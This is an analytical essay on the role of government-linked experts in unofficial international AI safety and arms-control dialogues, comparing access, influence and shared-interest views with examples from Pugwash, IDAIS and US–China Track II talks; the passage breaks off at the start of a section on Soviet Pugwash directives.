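# State-linked experts in international AI safety dialogues: what they add, what they cost, and how organizers should handle them

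## What state-linked experts are, and how unofficial talks between rivals work

State-linked experts are participants in unofficial international talks who have no official mandate, but whose job, funding, instructions or reporting duties tie them to a government. Both sides included such experts when American and Soviet scientists met privately during the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. They now attend AI safety dialogues, where experts from several countries discuss severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Opinions differ on whether their presence helps. An expert with access to a minister can pass an idea to someone able to act on it, but may also be speaking under orders or may later write a report on everyone else in the room.

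The fifth session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in 2023. The participants signed a joint statement, which appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they asked governments, especially those of the United States and China, to work on prevention.

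The four founders of the series came as scientists, but all of them work for public universities: Yao and Zhang for Tsinghua in Beijing, Russell for the University of California, and Bengio for the Université de Montréal. Bengio also chairs an international report on AI safety that governments commissioned. A rule against anyone on a public payroll would have kept out all four. Few people would say that Russell speaks for the state of California, but it is harder to judge whether Yao speaks for China, and the labels "independent" and "official" are too coarse to settle the question.

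### The three tracks

Diplomats and scholars sort talks between rivals into tracks. Track I talks are official talks between governments, whose delegates speak for their state and can commit it. The newest example on AI is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the two governments agreed to create in September 2026, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026).

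Track II means unofficial talks among non-officials from rival countries, meant to help with a dispute or a shared danger. In the 1960s, before the practice had this name, John Burton, a former Australian diplomat turned academic, used a method he called "controlled communication" in a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), he made the outsider a facilitator, who helped the parties analyse the conflict together and write their own proposals, and did not offer a settlement.

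The name "Track II" comes from a 1981 magazine article by Joseph Montville, then a US diplomat. Twenty-five years later, in *Track Two Diplomacy*, Montville quoted his first definition, which described "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that was always open-minded, often altruistic, and reliant on people's capacity "to respond to good will and reasonableness". By 1987 he had written a more restrained definition, in which Track II helped official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without bargaining for advantage, and was "in no way a substitute" for Track I.

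Neither wording settles who may take part. "Unofficial" describes the conversation, and someone who works for a ministry can still take part in an unofficial conversation. Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, reviews several attempts to define Track II more clearly, whether by typical activity, type of participant or place in a negotiation, and concludes that no definition will cover every case. He notes that participants range from people entirely removed from official life to officials "acting in their private capacity". The United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, has a handbook for practitioners, *Conducting Track II*, that does not distinguish Track II work by officials from Track II work by anyone else.

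This vagueness allows opposite descriptions of much the same people. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who helps run an American dialogue with Tsinghua, describes Track II as talks between former officials and experts without a government affiliation, although Tsinghua is a state university. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, about a similar meeting in May 2024, describes the participants as "influential experts from those countries with close government ties". Both descriptions can be fair, depending on what counts as a government tie.

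Montville's appeal to goodwill has held up less well. Hass's colleague R. David Edelman told Brookings that their dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest," since neither government trusts the other on AI and both fear an unintended war. Jones argues that "diplomacy" is also a misnomer, since only people who represent a state are diplomats. Governments have long guarded that privilege. The Logan Act of 1799 sets a prison term of up to three years for US citizens who, without authority, deal with a foreign government to influence a dispute with the United States, though no court has ever convicted anyone under it.

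Track 1.5 talks lie in between. They are unofficial, but officials attend them in a personal capacity. Some writers stretch the label to cover non-officials who come with something close to instructions from their governments. This blurs the difference between holding office and having instructions, and either can be true without the other.

### How a meeting runs

A Track II series usually has a host institution on each side. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened theirs on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. The hosts choose the participants, agree on an agenda and often adopt the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who was there. The hosts also keep up contact between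 sessions. For example, Fynn Heide, head of the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS, led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua a month before the London meeting, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

According to DefenseScoop, the two sides in the Thailand series began by defining their terms. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that they talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both published their definitions. They also played out scenarios between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In one, a weapon's algorithm fails and the weapon kills the other side's pilot, and the players discover that nobody believes it was an accident. That led them to guidelines for testing military AI and to the question of how a country could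 credibly investigate its own accident.

The American team met Pentagon officials before flying to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The governments are not bound by the result. Edelman told Brookings that they can take up some of the ideas or walk away, and that they keep "total deniability".

### A scale of state linkage

Positions that tie an expert to a state range from nearly universal to secret. The table lists cases from China, Russia and Iran alongside cases from elsewhere.

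| Position | China, Russia, Iran | United States and other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of a public university | Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley |
| Adviser to a ministry or to governments | Xue Lan, Tsinghua dean, who has chaired an AI governance committee for China's science ministry | Yoshua Bengio, chair of the international AI safety report |
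| Staff of a state think tank or institute | Wei Kai, of an academy under China's industry ministry; researchers at the Russian International Affairs Council, which Russia's foreign ministry co-founded, or at the Iranian foreign ministry's Institute for Political and International Studies | Staff of the research centres that RAND runs for the US government |
| Retired officer or diplomat | Fu Ying, former Chinese vice foreign minister | Jack Shanahan; Dan Baer, former US ambassador |
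| Serving official in a personal capacity | An unnamed "Chinese official" whom an American participant in the Thailand series recalled | Ong Chen Hui, of Singapore's media and technology regulator |
| Undeclared intelligence officer | Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer who studied in Washington as a Brazilian | Michael Josselson, the CIA officer who ran the Congress for Cultural Freedom, a Cold War organizer of conferences for intellectuals |

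Several of these people have signed IDAIS statements, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists their names with job titles. The titles are of limited help because the list gives no position for Fu Ying and Dan Baer, the two former diplomats.

The table has no row for staff of private companies, though they can have a large stake in what a government thinks of them. The signatories at the 2025 session in Shanghai included Sam Bowman of the American AI company Anthropic and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to two others, xAI and Scale AI. About a week before the session opened, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Scale AI also worked for the US military. By the standard that would make a researcher at a Chinese defence supplier state-linked, both men were state-linked too, though this is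 little evidence of what either said in Shanghai.

### Four kinds of tie

A person's position on the scale is only a rough guide to their obligations. The term "government links" often covers four kinds of ties, each of which affects a meeting differently.

Employment concerns who pays the expert's salary and who can end the expert's career. It makes dissent riskier. Although both are public employees, a tenured professor in California risks little by publicly contradicting Washington, while a Tsinghua professor risks much more by publicly contradicting Beijing.

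Funding concerns the money behind the expert's institution or behind the meeting itself. It bears mostly on which questions people take up and which they leave alone. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose leaders signed several IDAIS statements, takes money from the central government and from the city of Beijing while also building advanced models. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, find arguably no American equivalent. They advise organizers to seek non-partisan funders, so that neither bloc can call the event the other's project. (Heide, one of the three, is the same Heide who runs the Safe AI Forum.)

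Instructions, or directives, are what a government tells its participants before a meeting, in writing or in conversation. They limit what participants can say there, and they are the hardest government tie for outsiders to see. Shanahan's team discussed its plans with the Pentagon in advance, and a Chinese counterpart could not have told whether this was courtesy, coordination or something closer to direction. Outsiders would be just as unsure about a Chinese professor who had visited the foreign ministry the week before.

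Many organizers want participants to report back after the talks. Access, the ability to put a point to people who decide policy at home, depends on this reporting. A former senior US official in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that people like him and Shanahan "basically debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and that he hoped the Chinese side did the same.

An expert's employer can be a poor guide to their ties to a government. Shanahan, a retired officer, no longer worked for the Pentagon, but he had closer contact with it before and after the meeting than most employees of public universities ever have with their governments. Judged only by employer, he would seem less state-linked than Russell, who works at a public university.

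### Why few experts in one-party states lack a link

In China, the state or the Communist Party is involved in nearly every institution where a person could become an expert on AI or arms control. Of the fifteen signatories of the 2025 Shanghai statement who were based in mainland China, eleven worked for public universities, a ministry's academy or a government-backed laboratory, three came from private ventures, and the other was Fu Ying. The private ventures are not fully independent of the Party either, since its constitution calls for a Party organization in any enterprise with three or more Party members. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law also obliges every organization and citizen to support state intelligence work.

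Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections than Americans on average. They expect these connections to limit what Chinese participants can say and to affect how others interpret it. They do not see this as a reason to exclude Chinese participants, and they point out that Soviet scientists at the Cold War's Pugwash conferences had a similar relationship with their government.

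Russia and Iran are not one-party states like China, but there too, the experts who can travel to a meeting and go home safely are mostly people whose governments accept their going. Russian law makes it an offence to take part in the work of foreign organizations that the authorities have declared "undesirable", including well-known Western think tanks. Iranian courts have imprisoned scholars over their foreign contacts.

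A rule of "independent participants only" therefore causes problems under either definition of independence. If it means having no public salary, the rule excludes most of the Chinese signatories in Shanghai, as well as Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. If it means freedom from directives, organizers cannot check it. Applying the salary test to Chinese applicants and the directives test to Americans would amount to a test of nationality. Emigrants and students abroad could meet either definition, but few of them have access.

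### Trust and influence work

Arguments about state-linked experts depend on whether the talks build trust and whether one side is using them for influence work. "Trust" and "influence work" therefore need definitions that an observer could check.

Trust is a justified willingness to rely on what another party says or promises. One side relies on another when it does something that would seriously harm it if the other had lied, such as sharing a security weakness or giving up an inspection. That reliance is justified when someone has checked the other side's earlier statements and found them true, or when a procedure would expose a lie. Friendship is different from trust. Montville recalls that when a Palestinian negotiator in the Oslo talks of the early 1990s fell gravely ill, the press reported Israelis in tears at his bedside. Such goodwill is rare, and Montville raises the unsolved problem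 of how to transfer it to leaders and publics. In the Green-Land exercise, by contrast, the players assumed no goodwill and looked for an accident investigation that a suspicious government could believe.

The social events that Guest and colleagues recommend for creating "high-trust relationships" mostly create goodwill, which may make trust easier to build later. Their advice that participants should understand the limits of one another's influence bears more directly on trust, because a scientist who seems to promise something loses credibility when their employer doesn't do it, even if the scientist was sincere.

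Influence work is an organized effort by a state to shape what foreigners believe, say or do while hiding or playing down its own part. This concealment separates it from ordinary persuasion. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York organization that convenes unofficial talks between rivals, lists "promoting America's strategic interest" among its aims in *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, so a guest who reads it knows what to expect. By contrast, the CIA paid for the conferences and magazines of the Congress for Cultural Freedom through foundations, and many of the writers who took part learned of the CIA's role only from the press in the 1960s.

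Evidence of influence work would include money routed through a front, a participant who gives a false employer, or a change to a joint statement traced to an undisclosed ministry order. Agreement with one's own government is weak evidence. A Chinese scientist who attacks American chip export controls may think they are wrong, just as an American may sincerely defend them. The deniability that Edelman counts as a strength of Track II makes influence work harder to identify, because a government that can disown a participant's idea could also have supplied it.

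Espionage differs from persuasion because a spy at a meeting collects information and need not try to change anyone's mind. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that every session included someone there to collect information, and did not object: "We actually want to impart information."

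## Three views of state-linked participants

Few people who run, fund or criticize unofficial talks dispute that governments brief some participants beforehand and hear from them afterwards. People disagree about what this implies. Some value state-linked experts because they can reach policymakers (the access view). Others think rival governments send them to shape what foreigners believe (the influence view). A third group thinks the same person often does both, and that organizers should plan for this (the shared-interest view).

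### The access view

Outsiders have few ways to influence policy in a one-party state. They cannot lobby its legislature or fund a critical think tank in its capital. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, calls unofficial talks one of the only options donors have in such countries, and a cheap one at $100,000 to $300,000 per session. Founders Pledge has a stake in this conclusion because it has supported several US–China dialogues, including the one that Brookings runs with Tsinghua.

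The access view holds only if state-linked experts can reach decision makers, a centralized government carries out what its leaders accept, and participants learn things at the meetings that are worth passing on.

The usual example for the claim about reach is the Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both blocs to discuss nuclear weapons. Dissent was dangerous in the Soviet Union and few people could get through to the leadership. Yet these scientists got a hearing from Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev, according to Paul Rubinson's review of the research on Pugwash, which Founders Pledge quotes. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that the two sides complemented each other. At times the American scientists knew the dangers in detail but had little influence in Washington, while their Soviet colleagues knew less but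 had better access to their own leaders. Soviet moderates even depended on foreigners for basic figures on the military balance, which their own government withheld from them.

State-linked participants can also carry messages out of their governments. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US official told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised this fear in unofficial dialogues and that it reached the Pentagon's leaders that way, who then called their Chinese counterparts to calm them. The story comes from this one unnamed source, but an independent scholar with no contacts in the Chinese military could hardly have delivered such a warning.

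However, a tie to the state does not guarantee access. Most employees of state institutes never meet a minister. Those who do may not want to strain that relationship by raising an unwelcome idea from abroad. Even if they raise it, officials may not be receptive, since they are "instinctively wary" of such ideas, according to the magazine Canadian Government Executive.

### The paradox of state strength

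Evangelista concluded that foreign scientists had influenced Soviet security policy. As he recalls in his chapter *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia*, scholars who studied cross-border contacts between private groups in the 1970s expected these contacts to matter mostly in democracies and mostly outside security policy. By that reasoning, Soviet security policy should have been among the hardest things for foreign scientists to influence. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), he explained their influence by the structure of the Soviet state. Few people could bring a foreign idea into such a state, but once the general secretary had accepted one, its supporters could prevail against the ministries, the military and the arms industry, which would have had many chances to block it in a looser system.

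An example with invented numbers shows why this would make state-linked experts valuable. Suppose the chance of a foreign idea becoming policy is the chance that it reaches a decision maker multiplied by the chance that the government then carries it out. If these are 5% and 60% in a closed state, and 60% and 5% in an open state, the result is 3% in both. Suppose well-connected participants then raise the chance of reaching a decision maker by 15 percentage points. The result rises to 12% (20% × 60%) in the closed state but only to 3.75% (75% × 5%) in the open state, where the main obstacle is getting the government to carry out the idea.

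Evangelista finds that as the Soviet system changed after 1989, advocates of disarmament could campaign much more freely but got less of what they wanted carried out. He opens the chapter with a remark by Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, that people carry out orders from above only if shared interests, or obedience and fear, tie them to the centre: "When these are absent, the directive does not work." Evangelista also contrasts the Soviet system with Washington, where a joint project by American and Soviet scientists to monitor nuclear tests needed export licences, visas and permission to set up stations. Senior US officials were unenthusiastic, but their views had little effect because lower-level officials decided many of the questions by routine. Exports of sensitive equipment went through rather smoothly, while the visas ran into trouble.

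The paradox has a weak point in its second step. A centralized state carries out what its leader wants, so the leader must be open to the idea, and Gorbachev was unusual in this. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few bare accounts of the economic pressure on the country. They list Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* among the works on ideas. If the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race, its leaders may have taken up the scientists' arguments for a respectable reason to stop. The paradox also leaves out mass campaigns, a route that the freer system opened after 1989. A movement in Kazakhstan campaigned against the Soviet nuclear test site there, which closed in 1991.

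It is uncertain whether the argument applies to China. Evangelista reasons that a shift toward centralization should help outside advocates, other things being equal. Those other things include a leader who is looking for a new policy. Founders Pledge applies this reasoning to Xi Jinping's China, whose party-state copied the Soviet one, including the Politburo and the general secretary, but it calls the comparison a major uncertainty.

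### Expert communities and the two routes

The remaining claim is that participants come home with something worth passing on. The standard source for this claim is Emanuel Adler's account of nuclear arms control. He uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of people with a recognized claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Members may come from different professions, but they share basic values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy they want adopted.

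In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Adler traces arms control to an American community of this kind. Its members included physicists from wartime weapons laboratories, economists and strategists from the RAND Corporation, and others from the president's science advisory committee. Its factions disagreed about a good deal but shared opponents, such as those who thought a nuclear war could be won. These experts worked out the theory that rival states could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. The US government based its negotiating position on the theory, which then spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 both governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.

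Many of the Americans in Adler's account were state-linked themselves. Jerome Wiesner directed the staff of a government study on surviving a nuclear attack, and its conclusions persuaded him that protecting the population was not really feasible. He later pressed that idea on governments.

Critics can also use Adler's account. Most of the ideas went from the Americans to the Soviets, and Washington had selected them before Moscow accepted them. In the East–West expert talks of the late 1950s, Western delegates often said that they should be able to convince the Eastern delegates by logical argument. A Soviet hardliner could have called the process an American influence campaign. The Americans argued for their position openly, which distinguished the process from influence work, but a hardliner had no reason to find that reassuring.

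*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Martin, 2022) distinguishes two routes by which a meeting is supposed to change policy. One is through new policy ideas. Participants know what worries their own government but do not have to defend its position, so they can look for options that officials have missed. They change their minds about some policy and tell officials at home, who act on it. Dalia Dassa Kaye describes a similar sequence in the Clingendael Institute's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, but adds a step in which participants filter the foreign ideas and make them their own before advising their government. A state-linked expert is well placed to do this, which matters because officials may reject an idea outright if it sounds foreign.

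The other route is trust. Participants share information about their governments' intentions and weapons capabilities, and they meet often enough to learn whom they can trust. Each side becomes more confident that the other would keep an agreement, which makes concessions less risky. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, still cites both routes when it urges Southeast Asian governments to reinforce their unofficial networks.

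The hardest claim to establish on the ideas route is that participants would not have changed their minds without the dialogue, since scientists also read journals. Martin's evidence comes from Pugwash, and a commenter who studies arms control objected that a case picked for its success is weak evidence about other talks. Martin replied that a few large successes may account for most of the value of Track II, so it makes sense to ask how good the best case was. That is a fair reason for a donor to study Pugwash, but an organizer of an ordinary meeting should expect much less.

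The evidence for the trust route is weaker than the route's popularity suggests. Many organizers appeal to research on contact between groups. A 2006 meta-analysis found that people with more contact tend to be less prejudiced, but the average correlation was −0.215, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge declines to rely on this research at all, because prejudice may not be what divides two governments, and because changing a professor's attitude does not change a ministry's. Tobias Böhmelt compared mediation efforts and found official mediation about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. But parties to milder disputes may be more willing to accept both, which would produce the same figure even if the unofficial talks had no effect.

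### The influence view

Alex Joske, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, makes the fullest recent case for the influence view in *Spies and Lies* (2022), a study of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. Joske argues that the MSS has gained more from misleading foreign elites about China's aims than from stealing secrets, a thesis the legal scholar Julian Ku sets out in his review, *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled* (2023). The MSS created or took over institutes and scholars that looked independent, and foreigners valued them as a way to learn about Chinese policy and perhaps to change it. On this account, the MSS draws foreigners in by offering the same access that makes state-linked experts attractive.

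The suspicion is older than Joske's book. The KGB and the Stasi, the Soviet and East German security services, put money and agents into Western peace movements, and a Reagan administration official called Pugwash's leaders "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse." The suspicion rests on two claims, that a one-party state controls whom it sends abroad and that its delegates change what foreigners think and advise. Five mechanisms connect these claims.

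Scripted positions are the easiest to observe. In formal sessions, Chinese participants often read prepared statements that follow the Party line, according to Founders Pledge, but they may speak more candidly in side conversations. An analyst who hears the same reassurance from a professor in Beijing, a retired general in Singapore and a researcher in Geneva may take it as three independent confirmations, though one office may have written all three. Scripted statements can also contain exaggerations. The engineer Missy Cummings warns that inflated claims about AI could push other countries into expensive attempts to match capabilities that may be unachievable.

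A script that everyone recognizes persuades few people, but they can learn from it what the government wants them to believe. Side conversations are harder to judge, because candour over a drink may be genuine or may be more carefully prepared than the script.

A front organization gains standing at home and abroad from the name of a respected foreign partner, without having to persuade anyone. Joske says this happened with the China Fund, which the financier George Soros set up in the 1980s. Rubinson makes a similar charge against the Soviet government, saying that it promoted peace initiatives in the late 1950s and early 1960s while using them to justify its own weapons development and its return to nuclear testing.

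But prestige can help reformers too. Founders Pledge says the "aura of authority and legitimacy" around eminent guests is one reason a neglected danger gets a hearing in a closed system. An organizer can seldom give prestige to the reformers in a delegation without also giving it to the ministry that sent them.

Cultivating promising foreigners takes longer. Chinese services tend to target influential individuals rather than whole populations, and they do so through "cutouts", intermediaries who hide the service's role, according to The Cipher Brief's review of Joske's book. In the United States, China scholars move back and forth between universities, think tanks and the National Security Council, so a young academic befriended now may later be a contact in the White House. Another review, in the Hamiltonian Journal, lists politicians, scholars and RAND employees among those who took part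 without knowing whom they were dealing with.

Advocates of Track II also want early contact. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist who ran private workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, said one benefit was that they produced "cadres of people" who might later negotiate officially. No one has a way to develop these future negotiators that would not also help an intelligence service.

Ku accepts that the MSS penetrated almost every form of high-level contact between American elites and China from the 1990s to the 2010s, but he doubts that this changed American policy. The message that China would rise peacefully fitted how China behaved in the early 2000s, when it was not actively pressing its claims in the South China Sea. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington also had its own reasons for wanting quiet relations with Beijing. Ku thinks the policy of engagement lasted too long,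 but would probably have lasted about as long without any spies. This is the most damaging objection to the influence view as a whole, because Joske's sources are much better evidence of who met whom than of what difference the meetings made.

Participants can collect information just by listening. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from the MSS and other services. Without hearing a secret, they can learn a lot, including who speaks first, whom the others defer to, and which proposals make a delegate wince. Americans also value talks for the information they provide. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 for renewed AI talks with Chinese officials, saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She added that by cutting itself off, the United States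 would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

Some organizers welcome participants who collect intelligence, because an intelligence report may get a reassuring message to top leaders faster than a professor could. This argument holds for messages about intentions but is weaker for technical knowledge, which is a large part of AI safety. Training a model on human feedback, for example, can make it safer and also makes it more useful, so a visitor who collects good safety advice may use it to build a better product.

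Self-censorship by hosts is the best-documented problem, mostly by people who favour unofficial talks. Rueland (2002) credits Asian dialogues with helping to shape a regional security identity, but lists closeness to government and lack of independence among their flaws. In 2000 Herman Kraft, a Philippine political scientist, called the problem an "autonomy dilemma" in an article that Ball and Kwa (2010) reprint in *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*. Unofficial networks get their influence from good relations with officials, and the need to protect those relations makes them more cautious about what they say.

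Kraft's main case is the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network of national committees founded in 1993. Its founders wanted to engage China and thought an unofficial forum would be a safe place to discuss Taiwan. China would join only if the forum never discussed Taiwan and Taiwan had no committee, and the other members agreed. In 2009 the Chinese committee was still presenting conditions for Taiwanese scholars to attend the general conference, including a pre-approved list of names.

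Smaller states did much the same. In 1997 some members of ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian institutes, drafted a statement against Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia. Other members objected that it would interfere in a neighbour's affairs, and the network never issued it, although some foreign ministers received copies. Sheldon Simon, whose study Ball and Kwa also reprint, observed that such specialists tend to limit their ideas to what they believe governments will accept.

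Not all of this was influence work. China stated its conditions openly, and the members who stopped the Cambodia statement gave their reasons to colleagues. CSCAP also benefited from its concession. By 2009 some of its study groups' reports had a prominent place in the meetings of the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments discuss security. Kraft concluded that unofficial networks may have to live with the dilemma. The concession still has a real drawback, because readers of CSCAP's publications would not learn from them that one of the region's most dangerous disputes was off the agenda.

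The influence view, if applied evenly, also covers Western organizers. Founders Pledge describes dialogues as a way to shape policy in several countries at once, including countries where foreigners are not allowed to fund advocacy, and warns that a host government could see such a dialogue as an influence operation. Like Guest and colleagues, it recommends neutral funders. It also advises organizers to ask the other side what it thinks of a problem rather than tell it what to do.

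Ku's own advice is to keep talking to Chinese contacts but to apply an "MSS discount" to what most of them say. This is a different view of the problem, though nobody knows how large the discount should be.

### The shared-interest view

R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass both worked in government before joining the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In a July 2026 conversation for Brookings, they take the lack of trust as given and start from what both governments fear, including an unintended war and the use of AI by terrorists or criminals for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On this view, a delegate can carry messages, collect intelligence and speak honestly as a scientist at the same meeting, and organizers need not decide which role is the real one.

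In the 1960s Henry Kissinger, then a professor, attended several Pugwash meetings and through that network was invited to Prague. There, in 1967, Antonín Šnejdárek, who had ties to both Pugwash and Czech intelligence, told him that the Soviets worried about a rapprochement between the United States and China. Two years later Kissinger became national security adviser, and he went on to pursue that rapprochement. Founders Pledge, which takes the story from the historian Niall Ferguson, thinks Kissinger might well have reached the idea without Pugwash. Still, a rule against participants with intelligence ties would have excluded Šnejdárek.

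The shared-interest view assumes that a common danger is enough to get rivals talking and keep them talking. Edelman finds it significant that people in Beijing now say the technology is moving too fast for their own government to keep up, something he is used to hearing in Washington. Hass adds that progress over seven years was "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden gains. But a deceiver would also open with a claim of shared interest, as in the message of China's peaceful rise, which Joske attributes to the MSS. Two governments can also both want to stop criminals from using a cyberweapon while each wants to keep it for itself.

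A further premise is that listeners can learn from a statement without believing the speaker. Founders Pledge puts this in terms of Bayes' rule, which can be written as follows:

odds after hearing a claim = odds before × (chance of hearing it if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

At one nuclear dialogue, Chinese delegates gave assurances that China would not make atomic threats over Taiwan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance this is true, and that delegates would give the assurance 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The assurance is then only about 1.06 times as likely if true, so the listener's confidence rises to 51%. Now suppose the delegates instead offer something they would offer 60% of the time if China planned no such threats, but 5% of the time if it did. That offer is 12 times as likely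 if China plans no threats, so confidence rises from 50% to 92%. The size of the increase depends on this ratio, not on whether the speaker is sincere.

This works best for claims about activities that leave traces. Large AI projects need a great deal of hardware, so analysts can compare a delegate's account with what they know of chip supplies. Software is much harder to verify from outside, so an assurance about what a model can do, or how a military means to use it, may have a ratio close to one however the meeting is arranged. Comparing several dialogues helps only if their sources are independent, because three delegates with the same script count as one source.

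The remaining premise is that good procedure can limit the harm. Founders Pledge recommends briefing participants beforehand, going over doubtful claims with them afterwards, asking for evidence, and excluding some topics. Hass draws a lesson about preparation from the Biden administration's only official AI dialogue with China, which he calls "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and outcomes. Better preparation might have helped whether or not the participants were sincere.

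But the hosts must enforce the procedure, and Kraft's dilemma applies to them. A host who has spent years building a relationship with a Chinese institute will find it awkward to ask its delegates for evidence in front of everyone. Most of the testimony that such design works also comes from those who run or fund such talks, including Edelman, Hass and Founders Pledge.

Edelman expects less from access than proponents of the access view do. He says a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than official talks and should hope to contribute better ideas. Officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so outsiders can do that work for them. Founders Pledge partly disagrees and advises against funding talks that have no connection to policymaking. USIP also finds that unofficial talks succeed most when they have such a connection. On Edelman's view, an organizer could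 give up some official connections to get better scientists, but if Founders Pledge is right, the scientists' ideas might then have no influence on policy.

### Four questions that divide the views

The views part on four questions of fact. They make different predictions about each, roughly as follows.

| Question | Access view | Influence view | Shared-interest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free are the participants? | Free enough to change their minds and argue for a new idea at home | Free to vary the wording of an official message | Freer on some topics than others; hosts should assume that directives exist |
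| Do they change policy at home? | Yes, above all in centralized states | Hardly; they work on foreign policy, not their own | Sometimes, when leaders already have a reason to move |
| Can others check what they say? | Often enough for trust to grow | Seldom on intentions, where deception pays most | It depends on the claim, so meetings should favour claims that others can test |
| Do they sway foreign participants? | Yes, by informing them | Yes, by misleading them | To some extent; briefings before and after can reduce it |

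An observer can judge how freely participants could speak by checking whether any departed from their government's position before it changed, and by reading any directives since released from the archives. A lack of dissent is ambiguous, because participants may agree with their government.

Showing that a meeting affected policy in a participant's home country requires tracing the idea from the meeting to the decision, and showing that cost or pressure from a rival would not have led to the same decision at about the same time. It is not enough that a scientist proposed something and a leader later did it.

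Whether a delegate's statements can be checked is separate from whether the delegate can speak freely. A delegate under strict orders may say something that an inspector can later confirm, and one who speaks freely and sincerely may still be wrong about what the military is doing.

It is hardest to measure whether foreign participants are swayed. This requires comparing their advice before and after the meetings, and comparing both with the advice of similar people who did not attend. Ku's complaint about *Spies and Lies* is essentially that it lacks such a comparison. Advocates of the trust route need one just as much, since a foreigner who comes home more trusting may have learned something true or been fooled.

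## How free such experts are: Soviet and Chinese scientists at the Pugwash conferences

The archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences holds the directives given to Soviet delegates to the early Pugwash conferences and the reports the delegates wrote when they got home. Outsiders rarely get to read a government's directives to participants in unofficial talks. The historian Fabian Lüscher used these papers to work out how much freedom the delegates had. His study appears in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), which also includes studies by Paul Rubinson on the American group and Gordon Barrett on the Chinese.

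### How the conferences began

In London in July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto with eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein. It called for an end to the arms race and asked scientists to meet. Russell had sent a draft to one Soviet scientist, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. The Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee approved Skobel'tsyn's reply, which was cautiously positive but included a request to edit the final text in person. That never happened, and no Soviet scientist signed.

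Russell and his colleagues planned a conference in India, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain. They accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, to pay for one at his lodge in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists met there in July 1957. A small Continuing Committee organized further conferences, one or two a year, and decided whom to invite, often on personal recommendation. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one, according to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020).

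Participants were supposed to come as individuals, not as representatives of a country, but the Soviet participants came through the Academy of Sciences, and the party leadership approved their names. Their leader, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, was a vice president of the Academy and a former deputy minister who had joined the party in 1932. In October 1956 he met Russell in Wales to discuss the planned conference. Russell asked him about the uprising in Hungary, which had begun two days earlier. By Topchiev's account, he replied that he could hardly say anything accurate, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted one another.

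### What the party asked of its scientists

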